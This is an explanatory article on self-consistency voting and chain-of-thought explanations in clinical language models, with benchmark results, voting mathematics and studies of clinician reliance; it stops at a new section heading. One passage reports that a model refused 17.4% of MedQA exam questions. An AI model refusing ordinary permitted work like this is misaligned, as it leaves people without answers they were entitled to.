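# Self-consistency prompting and model-written explanations in clinical language models: effects on errors and on clinicians' trust

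## How clinical language models answer questions, and what can go wrong

A clinical language model is a large language model, general or medically trained, that answers medical questions or supports clinical decisions. The best score above 95% on medical licensing questions, but they still make errors, and a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. Two techniques are meant to address this problem. Self-consistency means asking a model the same question several times and returning the most frequent answer, to reduce errors and show when an answer is uncertain. The other technique is to have the model write reasons for its answer, so that a clinician can judge whether to follow it. Both depend on how a language model produces text.

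### From question to answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word or part of a rarer word like "spironolactone". The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. The model's medical knowledge is stored in numerical weights set during training, and it doesn't consult a textbook while answering unless a developer has added a search tool. No step in this process checks whether the answer is correct.

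Consider a question with four options:

> A 62-year-old man with heart failure takes lisinopril. Two weeks after his doctor adds a second drug, his blood potassium is 6.1 mmol/L, which is too high. Which drug did the doctor most likely add? (A) Furosemide (B) Spironolactone (C) Hydrochlorothiazide (D) Amlodipine

The answer is B, because lisinopril and spironolactone both make the kidneys retain potassium. Suppose that a model has to reply with a single letter, and that it gives B a probability of 60%, A 25%, C 10% and D 5% (invented figures). Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so this model answers B every time. Temperature sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same model answers B in about six runs out of ten and A in one run out of four. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much the runs differ. If z_i is the score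 of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. The probability of B rises to 83% at T = 0.5 and falls to 43% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write step-by-step text before its final answer. For the question above, the model might write that lisinopril reduces the excretion of potassium, that furosemide and hydrochlorothiazide increase it, that amlodipine has little effect, and that spironolactone reduces it further, and only then give the letter B. These steps become part of the text from which the model computes the letter, so an intermediate result, once on the page, can inform what follows. So can an intermediate mistake. (Whether the steps show what really determined the answer is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

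Models that answer without writing out steps provide some evidence of what those steps contribute. Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, tested models that return a probability for each option in one pass and write no text. They compared two of these, Clef and Clef-flash, with the text-writing models they were built from. The text-writing models were 3 and 5 percentage points more accurate across 32 tasks, but 11 and 15 points more accurate on the five tasks that required clinical judgement, such as deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Yang and colleagues suggest that the missing intermediate steps explain the gap. Writing the steps also takes time. Text-writing models typically took 4.8 to 30.3 seconds per request, compared with less than half a second for the others.

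### The question sets and current scores

Three sets of questions recur in research on these methods. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) tested Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on all three in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*. Their results give a historical baseline.

| Question set | Source of the questions | Form | Development / test questions | Flan-PaLM, 2022 |
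|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US medical licensing examination | 4 or 5 options | 11,450 / 1,273 | 67.6% |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance examinations | 4 options | 187,000 / 6,100 | 57.6% |
| PubMedQA | Biomedical research literature | Question with an abstract; yes, no or maybe | 500 / 500 | 79.0% |

The potassium question imitates the style of MedQA, where a model often has to recall facts and then apply them to a particular patient. MedMCQA covers 21 medical subjects and leans more towards recall. In one sample item, which describes no patient, the candidate must say which of four ultrasound findings is most strongly associated with an abnormal number of chromosomes. PubMedQA is a reading test. In one item, the model has to infer from an abstract describing 88 small-bowel examinations whether the method used is effective and safe outside large hospitals (the answer is yes).

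Four years later, the best MedQA scores are close to the maximum. In July 2026, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) reported in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 96.0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 95.0%, both without chain-of-thought prompting. Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, was right on 96.6% of the questions it answered, but it refused 17.4% of the questions, and its score drops to 79.7% if refusals count as errors. In September, OpenEvidence's model Darwin achieved the first perfect score, according to Bruce (2026) in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. PubMedQA scores have changed much less. The models that Okonkwo and colleagues tested scored between 71.7% and 81.3%, although they answered without the elaborate prompts that Flan-PaLM had received. On MedXpertQA,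 a harder set of specialist questions, Fable 5 was right on 66.1% of the questions it answered, and GPT-5 scored 54.6%.

A method that reduces errors can add at most four points to GPT-5's score on MedQA, so a large gain on an older model may be weak evidence of how much the method would help a current one.

### Why examination scores miss clinical error

An examination question gives all the information needed and a short list that includes the right answer, but clinicians rarely have either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 correctly answered 92.7% of multiple-choice dermatology questions from existing question sets and 77.1% of open dermatology questions about case reports published after its training ended. Part of that drop may come from the change of format, since writing a diagnosis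 is harder than recognising one, but clinicians also have to reach a diagnosis without a list of options.

Real records are also long and scattered. *MLCR-AA*, a test by the independent evaluation company Artificial Analysis, uses fragmented medical files like those insurance reviewers read. A response passes only if it is complete and contradicts nothing in the record. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passes 43.9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest completeness score, 64.8%, but passes only 41.7% of the time, so more than a fifth of its responses are complete but contradict the file. GPT-6.2 Sol almost never contradicts the file (its accuracy score is 98.9%) but does not rank among the top three, presumably because it leaves too much out. The company's *Healthcare & Medical Index* measures healthcare work more broadly and gives medical knowledge only a quarter of the weight.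 The leading model on that index, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 58.

Language models that do well on medical exam questions can be much worse at making judgements about patients. The one-pass models that Yang and colleagues tested separated right from wrong options almost perfectly on MedQA, but the best of them assigned the correct level of urgency to only 56% of emergency patients, compared with 85% for triage nurses. Most research has not tested this kind of judgement. Yang and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in health care, of which 44.5% tested medical knowledge and 5% used data from real patient care.

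An examination counts every wrong answer the same, although some would merely waste a blood test and others could kill. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, had a radiologist label every option in 200 radiology questions according to whether acting on it could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement. Without any reference material, 34 models that ran on local computers averaged 73.5% accuracy, and 12.0% of all their answers were high-risk errors, which means nearly half of the wrong answers were dangerous. Higher accuracy did not always mean fewer high-risk errors. When the models received material from a multi-step search instead of a simple one, accuracy rose slightly, from 76.0% to 78.1%, but so did high-risk errors, from 9.6% to 10.3%, which an accuracy score alone would not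 have shown.

A model that scores well on medical exam questions can still write potentially harmful answers. Flan-PaLM had the best MedQA score at the time when Singhal and colleagues asked clinicians to review its longer answers to consumers' medical questions. The clinicians judged 29.7% of these answers potentially harmful, compared with 6.5% of answers written by other clinicians.

### Kinds of error, and which of them repetition can remove

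A model can get the potassium question wrong in several ways. It may lack the information that spironolactone, unlike most diuretics, makes the body retain potassium. Or it may have every fact right but make a reasoning error, for instance by describing all four drugs correctly and then choosing furosemide because it treats 6.1 as a low reading.

Other errors show up as differences between runs. With the probabilities given earlier, the model favours the right answer but still returns furosemide in a quarter of sampled runs. Greedy decoding would hide this, because the user would see B every time and not know that the model also gave A substantial probability. In a confident falsehood, by contrast, the model strongly favours a wrong answer. For example, it puts 95% of its probability on hydrochlorothiazide and fluently explains how that drug raises potassium, although it does not.

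These categories overlap. Missing knowledge and slips are causes of error, while variation and confident falsehood are patterns someone would see after asking the same question many times. Missing knowledge can produce either pattern, because the model may guess differently each time or repeat the same wrong answer.

Taking the most frequent answer from repeated samples removes an error only when the model gives the correct answer more often than any other. This corrects the quarter of runs that end in furosemide. It also corrects an occasional slip, because most of the other chains of thought will avoid it, but not a misreading that recurs in most chains. Sampling cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. At best, scattered answers show the user that the model is guessing. When the model is confident in a false answer, nearly every sample repeats it, so the user sees no such sign. A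 wrong answer that most or all samples give because they come from the same mistaken model is called a shared error.

It does not seem rare for different models to make the same kind of dangerous error. On the 15 questions that produced the most high-risk errors in tests by Wind and colleagues, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models chose a dangerous option. If different models make the same kind of mistake, repeated runs of a single model are unlikely to avoid it. Wind and colleagues also tried majority votes over up to 20 samples in a few representative models, and the average results changed by no more than one percentage point.

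### Trust and reliance

Some errors will get through, and their effect depends much on how the person reading the answer responds. Trust is a user's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is what the user does with the system's advice, and researchers measure it by whether the user's decisions follow that advice. Trust and reliance can differ, as when a doctor who rates a system poorly still accepts its suggestions at the end of a long shift. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. The tendency to overrely on advice from a machine is called automation bias.

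Chanda and colleagues measured both failures in an experiment with 46 physicians. Each physician answered dermatology questions alone, then saw the answer of an assistant called CORA with the sources it cited, and could revise their own answer. Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers then looked only at decisions where either the physician's initial answer or CORA's answer was right, but not both. In the 171 decisions where only CORA was right, physicians switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time, and the other 35.7% were cases of underreliance. In the 48 decisions where only the physician was right, physicians kept their answer 64.6% of the time, and the other 35.4% were cases of overreliance.

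By these counts, the physicians' accuracy would have been 87.5%, higher than what they achieved, if they had accepted every one of CORA's answers. But this would also have turned all 48 of those correct answers into wrong ones and made the physicians' accuracy depend on CORA's, which may be lower on real patients than on examination-style questions. If they had switched to CORA's answer only when it was right, they would have reached 94.0%. An explanation that makes clinicians more willing to accept every answer therefore moves them towards 87.5% at best, and to do better they need help telling right answers from wrong ones.

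## How self-consistency works

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency as a substitute for greedy decoding. It needs no further training or second model, so anyone who can send a model the same question several times can use it.

### The algorithm

The method has four steps:

1. Prompt the model for a chain of thought. Wang and colleagues put a few worked examples before each question (eight for arithmetic), and each example ended with "The answer is" and the result.
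2. Sample m outputs from the same prompt. Wang and colleagues usually took 40, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7.
3. Extract the final answer a_i from each output and ignore the reasoning. A short program can do this by reading what follows "The answer is".
4. Return the answer a that occurs most often:

â = argmax_a Σ_i 1[a_i = a]

The term 1[a_i = a] equals 1 if output i ended in answer a, and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a. Suppose 40 samples for the potassium question give 24 votes for B (spironolactone), 10 for A (furosemide), 4 for C and 2 for D. The method returns B, and the user doesn't learn about the ten votes for furosemide unless the software reports them. Counting works for answers that can match exactly, such as letters and numbers. Free-text answers need another way to decide which ones agree, which a later section covers.

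### Why counting answers amounts to summing over chains

Several chains of thought can end in the same answer. For the potassium question, the model's most probable chain might have a probability of 30% and reach furosemide (A) on the grounds that patients with heart failure often take it. Three other chains might have a probability of 20% each and reach spironolactone (B). One eliminates the other drugs, one uses spironolactone's effect on the kidney, and one uses the fact that doctors monitor potassium when they combine spironolactone with lisinopril. Greedy decoding may well follow the 30% chain and return furosemide, although the model's total probability for spironolactone is 60%.

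That total is a sum over every chain of thought r that the model could write for question q:

P(a | q) = Σ_r P(r, a | q)

Statisticians call this marginalising over r. There are too many possible chains to add up all their probabilities directly, but sampling gives an estimate. Each chain turns up in proportion to its probability, so B's share of the votes approaches 60% as the number of samples grows.

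Wang and colleagues report a model's answers to a question about a cyclist on a 60-mile trip who stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question asks how far apart the stops are. Greedy decoding subtracted only the 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45.

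Voting also adds little when a model replies with a single letter, because greedy decoding already returns the most probable letter. A vote can only return that same letter, and it takes more computation.

### Why every output gets one vote

The model assigns a probability to each output it writes, so a vote could give more weight to more probable outputs. Wang and colleagues tried this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with PaLM-540B, the Google model later developed into Flan-PaLM.

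| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no vote | 56.5% |
| One vote per output | 74.4% |
| Votes weighted by length-normalised probability | 74.1% |
| Votes weighted by raw probability | 59.9% |
| Highest average length-normalised probability, whatever the number of votes | 22.1% |

The raw probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the text gets longer. Length normalisation replaces the product with a geometric mean. For an output of K tokens, where p_k is the probability of token k given the text before it, the weight is

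w = exp((1/K) Σ_k log p_k)

Wang and colleagues found that these weights were nearly equal for different outputs, so the weighted vote was almost a plain count. They took this as a sign that the model's probabilities could not separate its correct solutions from its wrong ones. Weighting by raw probability favours short outputs and counts probability twice, because probable outputs already appear more often among the samples. Without the count, accuracy fell far below that of greedy decoding, as the last row of the table shows.

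### The original results and a recent comparison

The method became well known for raising accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, averaged over ten runs of 40 samples each. Other gains were smaller. PaLM-540B improved from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues advised starting with 5 or 10 samples, which usually gave most of the benefit.

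Those models made many errors that varied from run to run, and current models make fewer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) took five samples per question from six large reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Voting added less than two percentage points to each model's score. GPT-5 gained the most, rising from 97.3% to 99.0%, which removed 18 of its 28 errors. But in a separate run of the same test, GPT-5 had scored 98.8% with one response per question, so part of the gain may reflect an unlucky first sample.

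### When a vote helps

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be more reliable than its members. His theorem assumes two options and independent voters who each have the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the number of voters, taken to be odd, grows.

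Take p = 0.6. With three votes, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 votes, at least six have to be right:

P = Σ_{k=6}^{11} C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k) ≈ 0.75

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k votes are right. With 101 votes, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If p is 0.4, the majority is right about 25% of the time with 11 votes and 2% with 101.

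With more than two options, the right answer can win the vote without a majority, as long as it is the most frequent. On a four-option question, it can win with slightly more than a quarter of the probability if the wrong answers split the rest evenly. Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, calculated how the distribution of wrong answers affects a model whose individual samples are right 30% of the time, wrong 60% and unusable 10%. A vote of 16 samples is right 7.4% of the time if all the wrong samples give the same answer, and 88.7% of the time if each is equally likely to give any of 32 wrong answers.

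In practice, a model's wrong answers do vary from sample to sample, at least in mathematics. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, to each of 500 competition problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the right answer was the most frequent one on 45%. *CITE* (2026) describes cases with even more variation, in which the most likely answer had 20–30% of the probability and thousands of others shared the rest.

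Multiple-choice medical questions leave less room for this because they have only three or four wrong options, which examiners write to be tempting. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, point out that a single plausible wrong option can attract nearly all of a model's wrong votes. A gain on open mathematics problems may therefore overstate the gain from the same number of votes on an exam like MedQA.

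### A worked example

Consider 100 questions of three kinds. The probabilities are invented.

| Number of questions | Chance that one sample is right | Most common wrong answer | Expected right answers, one sample | Right answers, very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | At most 0.1 | 45 | 50 |
| 25 | 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 25 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| **100** | | | **65** | **75** |

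Voting raises accuracy from 65% towards 75%. It makes the model reliable on the 75 questions where the right answer is the most common one, but removes its occasional successes on the other 25. The change happens gradually as votes are added. On any of those 25 questions, the right answer still wins about 8% of the time with 40 votes and about 1% with 100.

Bay and Yearick prove that as the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes converges to its probability, so the winning answer converges to the model's most probable one. Accuracy therefore levels off at the proportion of questions for which that answer is correct. On the competition problems, it levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. At least one of the 256 samples was correct on 88% of the problems, so voting often failed to select a correct answer that the model had produced.

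Voting can raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on some questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) compared a single sampled answer with a vote among 64 samples on 198 graduate-level science questions. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, but voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions, by as much as 47 percentage points. A few large gains, of up to 66 points, outweighed these losses. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern, with losses on 65.7% of the questions, but its single answers were barely better than guessing. Both models are weak by current standards. A stronger model would have fewer questions on which a wrong answer is the most common one, but more votes would still lower its accuracy on those questions.

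### Why more votes cannot correct a shared error

Treating 40 matching answers as 40 separate opinions is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar mistake about juries. Jurors who never speak to each other can still make the same error because they have all heard the same misleading witness. Their votes are independent only once we account for everything they share, and then each juror is not guaranteed to be right more often than wrong.

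Samples from a language model have even more in common than jurors do, because they come from the same weights and prompt and differ only in the random draws. Once the model and the question are fixed, the samples are independent. Bay and Yearick checked this by comparing five sampling sessions on the competition problems, and found that the success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions (a correlation of 0.0007, where 0 means no dependence). Across the whole set of problems, however, the correlation between two attempts at the same problem was 0.40. If one attempt is right, the problem is probably one the model handles well, so the next attempt is likely to be right too, while a wrong attempt makes another wrong one more likely.

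So extra samples give a more precise estimate of which answer the model favours, but they add no new evidence about the patient. If the model assigns hydrochlorothiazide a 95% probability, as in the earlier example of a confident falsehood, about 38 of 40 samples will name that drug, as will about 3,800 of 4,000.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers such a fixed preference explains. They estimated a model's preferences on each question from some of its runs, simulated independent votes with those preferences, and compared the simulated agreement with the model's actual agreement in another run. For five openly available models on two sets of questions, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59–78% on open mathematics problems. The remainder could come from preferences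 that shifted between runs. The GPT-4.1 data also came from a different sampling procedure, so the difference between its results and those of the other models may not be due to the model itself.

Voting adds so little to strong models partly because they repeat the same errors across samples. When the large models in Ku's test missed a question, they typically gave the same wrong answer in all five samples. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a similar problem in tasks that require a series of actions, where voting added at most two points because an early wrong action led to the same wrong answer in run after run.

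Correcting an error that the samples share requires changing something they have in common, such as how the question is presented. When Li and Li shuffled the input for each sample in a word-sorting task, the vote's accuracy rose by 21.1 points, while the accuracy of single samples stayed almost the same. The shuffling had spread the wrong votes over more answers. Changing the order of the options in a medical question might likewise spread out errors that depend on that order, but not errors that come from missing knowledge.

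Another option is to poll different models, but they often make the same mistakes, as the dangerous errors that Wind and colleagues recorded suggest. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine models used as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The standard formula for the effective number of independent votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of votes and ρ is their correlation. The nine models were therefore equivalent to about two independent ones.

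### Cost and early stopping

Forty samples require about 40 times as much generated text as one. Generating them in parallel can shorten the wait, but it doesn't remove the extra computing cost. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of mathematics problems, using a second model to choose the most consistent answer rather than taking the most common one. Accuracy rose from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three, but only to 99.6% with 15, which cost about 15 times as much as one.

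A fixed number of samples is wasteful because questions differ. If the first ten answers to an easy question are identical, the next 30 will almost certainly change nothing. Adaptive sampling therefore checks the votes as they arrive and stops once the leader looks safe. In the method of Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, the software compares the leading answer, with v₁ votes, to the runner-up, with v₂. If x is the runner-up's true share of the probability that the two have between them, and every value of x is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the leader is really ahead is

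P(x < ½) = ∫₀^½ x^v₂ (1 − x)^v₁ dx / ∫₀^1 x^v₂ (1 − x)^v₁ dx

Sampling stops when this probability exceeds 95%. Three identical answers give 93.8%, and a fourth raises it to 96.9%. If one answer differs, the leading answer needs six votes instead of four. A vote of nine to one gives 99.4%, while a tie at four votes each gives 50%, so sampling continues up to the limit. Across 17 sets of reasoning and programming tasks, this rule needed on average 3.3 times fewer samples than drawing a fixed number, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%.

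Other rules make different compromises:

- Li and Li stop only when the remaining samples cannot change the winner. If the first nine of 16 planned samples agree, the other seven are irrelevant. This saved 28–30% of the samples and left every final answer unchanged.
- *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) describes sampling in small batches. This suits an impatient user, because checking after every single sample means waiting for each one to finish.
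- Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, also take account of the model's confidence in each response. They cut the cost by up to 70% on GSM8K with a small Google model and kept the same accuracy.

Close votes need many samples under any rule. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, prove for the two-answer case that the number of samples needed to identify the more probable answer grows at least in proportion to 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference between the two answers' probabilities. Halving this difference makes the minimum four times as large. Their rule can leave a question unanswered when its sample budget seems too small to settle the vote. On GSM8K, it used 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed eight, but left 18.8% of the questions unanswered.

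All these rules test whether the vote is settled, but a vote can settle on a wrong answer as quickly as on a right one. Liu and colleagues say their analysis cannot distinguish the two. A model that gives hydrochlorothiazide 95% of its probability will produce it four times in a row in 81% of cases, and the rule of Aggarwal and colleagues would then stop sampling and return it, even if it is wrong. A question on which the model's probability is split between two answers would get many more samples. Early stopping therefore uses the least computation on consistent errors, which are the hardest to notice.

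## What voting gains on medical examination questions

The gain from voting on medical examination questions has shrunk as models have improved. On MedQA, it was about seven percentage points for the best model of 2022 and about two for GPT-4 in 2023. In a 2026 test on radiology questions, it was less than one point. The studies had different baselines, and several researchers also changed the prompt when they added votes, so the size of each gain depends on what they compared voting with.

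### Early results with InstructGPT and Flan-PaLM

Liévin, Hother and colleagues tested voting with InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series, in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?* (2022). They took one answer from each of six prompts, rather than sampling one prompt repeatedly, and returned the most frequent answer. One prompt asked for the answer directly, and the other five used different wordings to ask for a chain of thought. Singhal and colleagues used the usual form of self-consistency, sampling 11 chains of thought per question from Flan-PaLM.

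| Model and method | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, direct answer | 46.0% | 44.0% | 73.2% |
| InstructGPT, one chain of thought (average of five prompts) | 46.1% | 40.4% | 59.9% |
| InstructGPT, vote over all six prompts | 50.0% | 42.4% | 70.4% |
| Flan-PaLM, direct answer after worked examples | 60.3% | 56.5% | 79.0% |
| Flan-PaLM, one chain of thought | 60.3% | 53.6% | 77.2% |
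| Flan-PaLM, vote over 11 chains of thought | 67.6% | 57.6% | 75.2% |

Singhal and colleagues compared a vote over 11 chains of thought with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved questions and the model gives only an answer. This comparison combines the effects of chain of thought and voting, but they also tested a single chain of thought separately. It gave no gain on any of the three sets, so on MedQA the whole improvement of 7.3 points, or about 93 of the 1,273 questions, came from sampling and voting. On MedMCQA, a single chain lowered the score by 2.9 points, while the vote raised it to 1.1 points above few-shot prompting.

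On PubMedQA, chain of thought lowered Flan-PaLM's score by 1.8 points and voting lowered it by another 2.0. Singhal and colleagues had not expected this and did not explain it. The second drop amounts to ten of the 500 questions and could be chance, but it could also be a case of voting amplifying an error that most chains share. (The 79.0% usually quoted for Flan-PaLM on PubMedQA is therefore a score without voting, while its headline scores on the other two sets include it.)

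InstructGPT's results follow a similar pattern. The vote beat the direct answer by four points on MedQA but scored lower on the other two sets. On PubMedQA, a single chain-of-thought answer was right only 59.9% of the time, and five of the six votes came from such answers. The vote still reached 70.4%, which means the chains often went wrong in different ways, but asking directly for the answer would have been more accurate and taken less compute.

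MedQA may gain most from voting because its questions are longer, averaging 117 words compared with 13 for MedMCQA. A chain of thought for a long question has more steps where an error can occur, and different chains can have errors at different steps.

Liévin and colleagues also had InstructGPT answer with passages from Wikipedia in the prompt. The passages raised the accuracy of its direct answers on MedQA by only 1.3 points, to 47.3%. A vote over six prompts with passages reached 49.3%, and adding six prompts without passages to the vote raised this to 53.1%. Mixing the two kinds of prompt seems to have helped more than the passages did, perhaps because it varied the information behind the answers as well as the wording of the prompt.

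Older models passed the examination with far more votes. Codex, a GPT-3.5 model trained on computer code, scored 60.2% on MedQA with 100 samples per question, just above the 60% pass mark. Llama-2, an open Meta model with 70 billion parameters, scored 62.5% with 50 samples. It is unclear how much of this came from voting. Liévin and colleagues report 52.9% for single answers from Codex, but they seem to have used a different prompt, and the 100-sample version also had five worked examples.

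### Shuffling the options before the vote

A language model can favour an answer option because of its position in the list, regardless of its content. An ordinary vote cannot remove this position bias, because the options appear in the same order for every sample.

The potassium question lists furosemide first. In an example with invented figures, the model picks the first option regardless of content in 30% of runs. In the other 70% it chooses by content, picking spironolactone 50% of the time, furosemide 30%, and each of the other two drugs 10%. Furosemide then gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51% of the votes and spironolactone gets 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%, so the majority vote is for the wrong drug.

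Suppose the software shuffles the options before each sample and translates each letter back into a drug before counting the votes. Each drug is then listed first in a quarter of the samples. Spironolactone gets 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.35 = 42.5% of the votes and furosemide gets 28.5%, so the vote picks spironolactone, the correct answer. Shuffling turns an error that all the samples share into one that differs between samples, which a vote can remove. It also removes some correct answers that were due to luck, since position bias helps when the right answer is in the favoured place.

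*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) made shuffling part of Medprompt, a procedure for improving GPT-4's answers without retraining it. The software first finds the five training questions most similar to the new one. It adds them to the prompt with chains of thought that GPT-4 wrote for them earlier, excluding any that ended in a wrong answer. GPT-4 then answers the new question five times, using a chain of thought and a new order of options each time, and Medprompt selects the most frequent answer. Five runs were few for the time, as Google's Med-PaLM 2 used up to 44 per question in a refinement procedure that the next section describes.

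Medprompt scored 90.2% on MedQA, compared with 81.4% for GPT-4 with five ordinary worked examples. Nori and colleagues added its components one at a time and attributed 3.4 points to chain of thought, 2.2 to few-shot examples and 2.2 to the shuffled vote. The gain from the vote equals about 28 of the 1,273 questions.

This estimate has two weaknesses. Nori and colleagues point out that the components overlap, so the gain credited to each depends on the order in which they were added. They also added shuffling and voting as a single component, so the estimate does not show how much five votes would have gained with the options in a fixed order. Increasing the votes from 5 to 11 and the examples from 5 to 20 together added only 0.4 points.

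### Models that reason at length by themselves

OpenAI trained o1-preview, released in September 2024, to reason at length before answering without being prompted to. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama et al., 2024) tested whether such a model still benefits from Medprompt's components. With a simple prompt and no examples, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA, almost six points more than GPT-4 with all of Medprompt. Adding five worked examples lowered o1-preview's accuracy, but voting over shuffled options raised it on every set of questions tested.

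On MedQA, that gain must have been small, because Nori and colleagues also report a score of about 96% for the version with five votes. That version cost about $500 for the whole test, or 40 cents a question. GPT-4o with Medprompt reached about 92% for a tenth of the price. Nori and colleagues suspected that 96% was close to the highest possible score, because some MedQA questions have faulty answer keys or missing information. Darwin later matched the key on every question, but matching a faulty key does not demonstrate medical skill.

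Nori and colleagues found another way to use more computation on a question. When prompted to take as much time as it needed, o1-preview wrote more reasoning and its accuracy tended to rise. Such a model can reconsider a step within a single chain, so it may catch some of the errors that voting among shorter chains would have removed. That would explain why voting helps it less, as was also the case for the large reasoning models in Ku's law school test.

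### Small models in 2026

Self-consistency relies on chains of thought, which can lower a small model's accuracy. This matters for the many hospitals that would prefer a model that runs on their own computers, because small models make many errors that voting could otherwise correct. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a medically trained Google model with four billion parameters, on 4,183 MedMCQA questions. It scored 47.6% with direct answers and 41.9% with chain of thought, which turned 750 right answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into right ones. In one case, the model correctly identified organophosphate poisoning and named atropine as the antidote, but it continued reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse.

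Some of this drop may come from how the researchers collected the answers. They cut off every output at 256 tokens, and their software took the first valid option letter it found. In one of their examples, the chain covers option A and breaks off partway through option B, and the software counts it as a vote for A.

They then had the model answer each of 1,000 questions with the options in four different orders, and took a vote over the answers. Decoding was greedy, so only the order varied. The vote was right on 49.0% of the questions, compared with an average of 45.1% for the individual orders. Direct answers in the original order were right on 47.6%, so the gain over them is much smaller and within the margin of error. The original order probably raised the model's score, because MedGemma chose option A on 45.9% of the questions and A was also the most common right answer, at 32.2%.

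Another experiment in the same study suggests a far stronger position bias, but its figures are hard to reconcile with the voting test. Shuffling the options once changed the model's answer on 57.8% of the questions and cut its accuracy to 27.3%. Moving every option along by one place cut accuracy to 20.2%, which is worse than guessing. Yet in the voting test, accuracy averaged 45.1% across four option orders and varied little between them. One of the two experiments may contain a scoring error.

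Sadanandan and Behzadan got their best result, 51.8%, without voting. They picked whichever of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability, rather than having it write out an answer. This took only one pass through the model. They also describe a test of ordinary self-consistency, with chains of thought sampled at a temperature of 0.7, but report no accuracy for it. Their study therefore doesn't show whether voting over chains would have recovered the 5.7 points lost by using chain of thought.

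Bahuguna's test on graduate-level science questions gives some idea of what to expect from ordinary self-consistency in models of this size. Voting helped slightly on average but did harm on most questions. Even the average gain disappeared for Qwen2.5-7B on the 151 of 198 questions that Bahuguna had set aside to confirm the first findings, where the model scored 31.8% both with one sample and with 64.

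The harm also varied by subject. For Qwen, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 66.7% of the chemistry questions and 36.8% of the biology questions. Biology is the closest of the three subjects to medicine, but the test included only 19 biology questions, too few to support a conclusion about medical questions.

Bahuguna tried to avoid the harm by voting only where it seemed necessary. The software took eight samples, accepted the leading answer if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise used a vote of 64 samples. This used over a third fewer samples than voting on every question, but Qwen's accuracy was almost the same, at 36.8% rather than 36.9%. Choosing the best number of samples for each question would have given 48.6%, but that would have required already knowing the answers.

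### Voting across different models

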